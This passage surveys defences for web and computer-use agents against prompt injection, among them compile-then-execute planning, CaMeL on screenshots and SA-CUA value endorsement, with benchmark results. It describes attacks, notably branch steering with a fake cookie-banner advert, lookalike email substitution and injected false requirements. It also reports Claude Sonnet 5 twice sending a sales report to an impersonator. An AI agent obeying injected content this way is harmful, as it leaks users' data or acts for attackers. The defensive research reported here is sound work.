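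Websites are harder to plan for than tools with fixed functions. Villa and colleagues argue that practically every browsing task depends on what the page contains, including what a given click will do. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) addresses this by describing each site through a trusted programming interface. A coding model writes and tests a Python program against that interface without access to the live site, and a separate engine then runs the program. Comments, reviews and advertisements remain untrusted no matter how the program retrieves them. The design assumes that the site's operator is trustworthy and requires an interface for every site the agent uses.

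### CaMeL on a computer screen

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to agents that work from screenshots. The planner writes the whole program before any model processes a screenshot, so it has to plan for what might appear. At each step, the program uses a quarantined vision model to identify what is on the screen, compares the result with an expectation such as "a cookie banner is visible", and follows the matching branch. An average plan has about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's original text-based tasks. Roughly half of each plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses.

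This version does cover pixels, since only the quarantined model sees the screen. But it leaves out CaMeL's policies, because a click at a pair of coordinates gives a policy little to check. The plan still limits which actions can occur, but nothing checks where the values came from.

The defence reduces task completion more than the headline figure suggests. According to the abstract, the system keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure is based on 109 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently solved without the defence. With the defence, the system solved 62 of them within five attempts, but users rarely get to pick the best of five, and it solved only 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt.

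The abstract also reports a 19% improvement for small open models, but the figure seems to compare up to three attempts with one. On first attempts, the small UI-TARS model solved 51 of 339 automatically scored tasks (15.0%) with the defence and apparently 60 (17.7%) without it. The defence also needed 1.88 times as many tokens.

The remaining attack, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, gives the agent no commands. Many plans begin by looking for a cookie banner and closing it, so the researchers built an advertisement that resembled one. The vision model mistook it for a cookie banner, and the agent opened the attacker's site by clicking to close it, as the plan specified. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the DOM and using a second vision model to check the first. The comparison caught the fake banner in one advertising format but not in another. The second model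 struggled to reject fake banners without also rejecting real ones. Slightly altering an advertisement's pixels defeated both checks.

A rebus and a picture that imitates a cookie banner both influence the agent through what a vision model takes them to mean, and neither has to contain a command. A rule against following decoded commands doesn't apply to the fake banner, because the agent is following its own plan and has mistaken the picture for a real banner.

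### Checking a value before trusting it

Seip and colleagues try to recover some of the lost usefulness with a system called SA-CUA. It hides the entire screen from the planner by default and reveals only the parts that fixed rules identify as trusted. If a rule is missing, the agent loses information, but the planner isn't exposed to an attack. On 160 hand-labelled captures, the system revealed no untrusted free text. It also hid between 62% and 77% of trusted items, depending on which model wrote the rules. An optional shortcut reveals prices, dates and other short values on the grounds that they can't express an instruction, although they can still be false.

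When the planner needs a value from a hidden region, a quarantined model extracts it as a specific type, such as an email address or a package name. The planner can't read the value or use it in a consequential action until the system has endorsed it. To endorse it, a component that hasn't seen the value works out what it should be from trusted sources, such as the user's request, an address book or an official registry, and ordinary code compares the two. The attacker can make this check fail but can't write text that gets a different value accepted, as might happen if a language model judged the value directly.

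The comparison below uses Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. In the first set of 65 tasks, the injected text claimed that a harmful step was necessary to finish the user's task. In the second set of 78, the attacker replaced a value the task needed, for example with a lookalike email address. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Measure | No isolation | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
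|---|---|---|---|
| False requirement: attack success | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| False requirement: task completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Replaced value: attack success | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Replaced value: task completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| No attack, OSWorld: task completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| No attack, web tasks: task completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA stopped every attack and kept most of the agent's usefulness on the attack tasks, but it roughly halved the number of tasks completed on the two ordinary benchmarks. The researchers designed many of the attack tasks around values that trusted sources could confirm. Ordinary tasks often lack such a source. For example, the only evidence that a laptop has the feature a user wants may be the seller's description. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, even with caching.

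The CaMeL result needs some caution because Seip and colleagues tested it as a competing system, in their own set-up and with planners its developers had not used. Its 0% attack success rate may also partly reflect how rarely its runs achieved anything. In the tests with replaced values, about 81% of them achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's.

SA-CUA does not guarantee protection against every attack. It protects against outside manipulation but not against the agent revealing private information, for instance in a public post. It also treats GitHub as a reference for checking values, although strangers can publish there.

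Strong models may need less of this protection for everyday use. The researchers tried ten of their hardest attacks on Claude models through Anthropic's ordinary interface, with its safety classifiers active. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injected instructions in two, both times sending a sales report to an impersonator with a similar email address. Ten attempts are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since a model that fails a quarter of the time would resist all ten about one time in eighteen.

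### What developers expect

OpenAI's *designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that defences can't rely only on filtering inputs. The company has found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people through plausible stories. It concludes that developers should design systems so that successful manipulation does limited damage. OpenAI had earlier admitted that it may never eliminate prompt injection completely.

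Anthropic has sounded more confident about Claude Code, its coding agent. According to Willison, it made auto mode the default there and made bold claims about how well the mode protects users against injection. In September 2026 Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode for which he claims an 80% success rate. His figure is for a coding agent, so it doesn't predict how often a browsing agent would fail.

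None of the designs for isolating agents guarantees protection against persuasion that stays within the user's task. If a user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie and the reviews are fake, an agent that follows every rule will still buy the wrong one. Villa and colleagues regard fake reviews as a problem for the platforms that host them, one that existed long before web agents.
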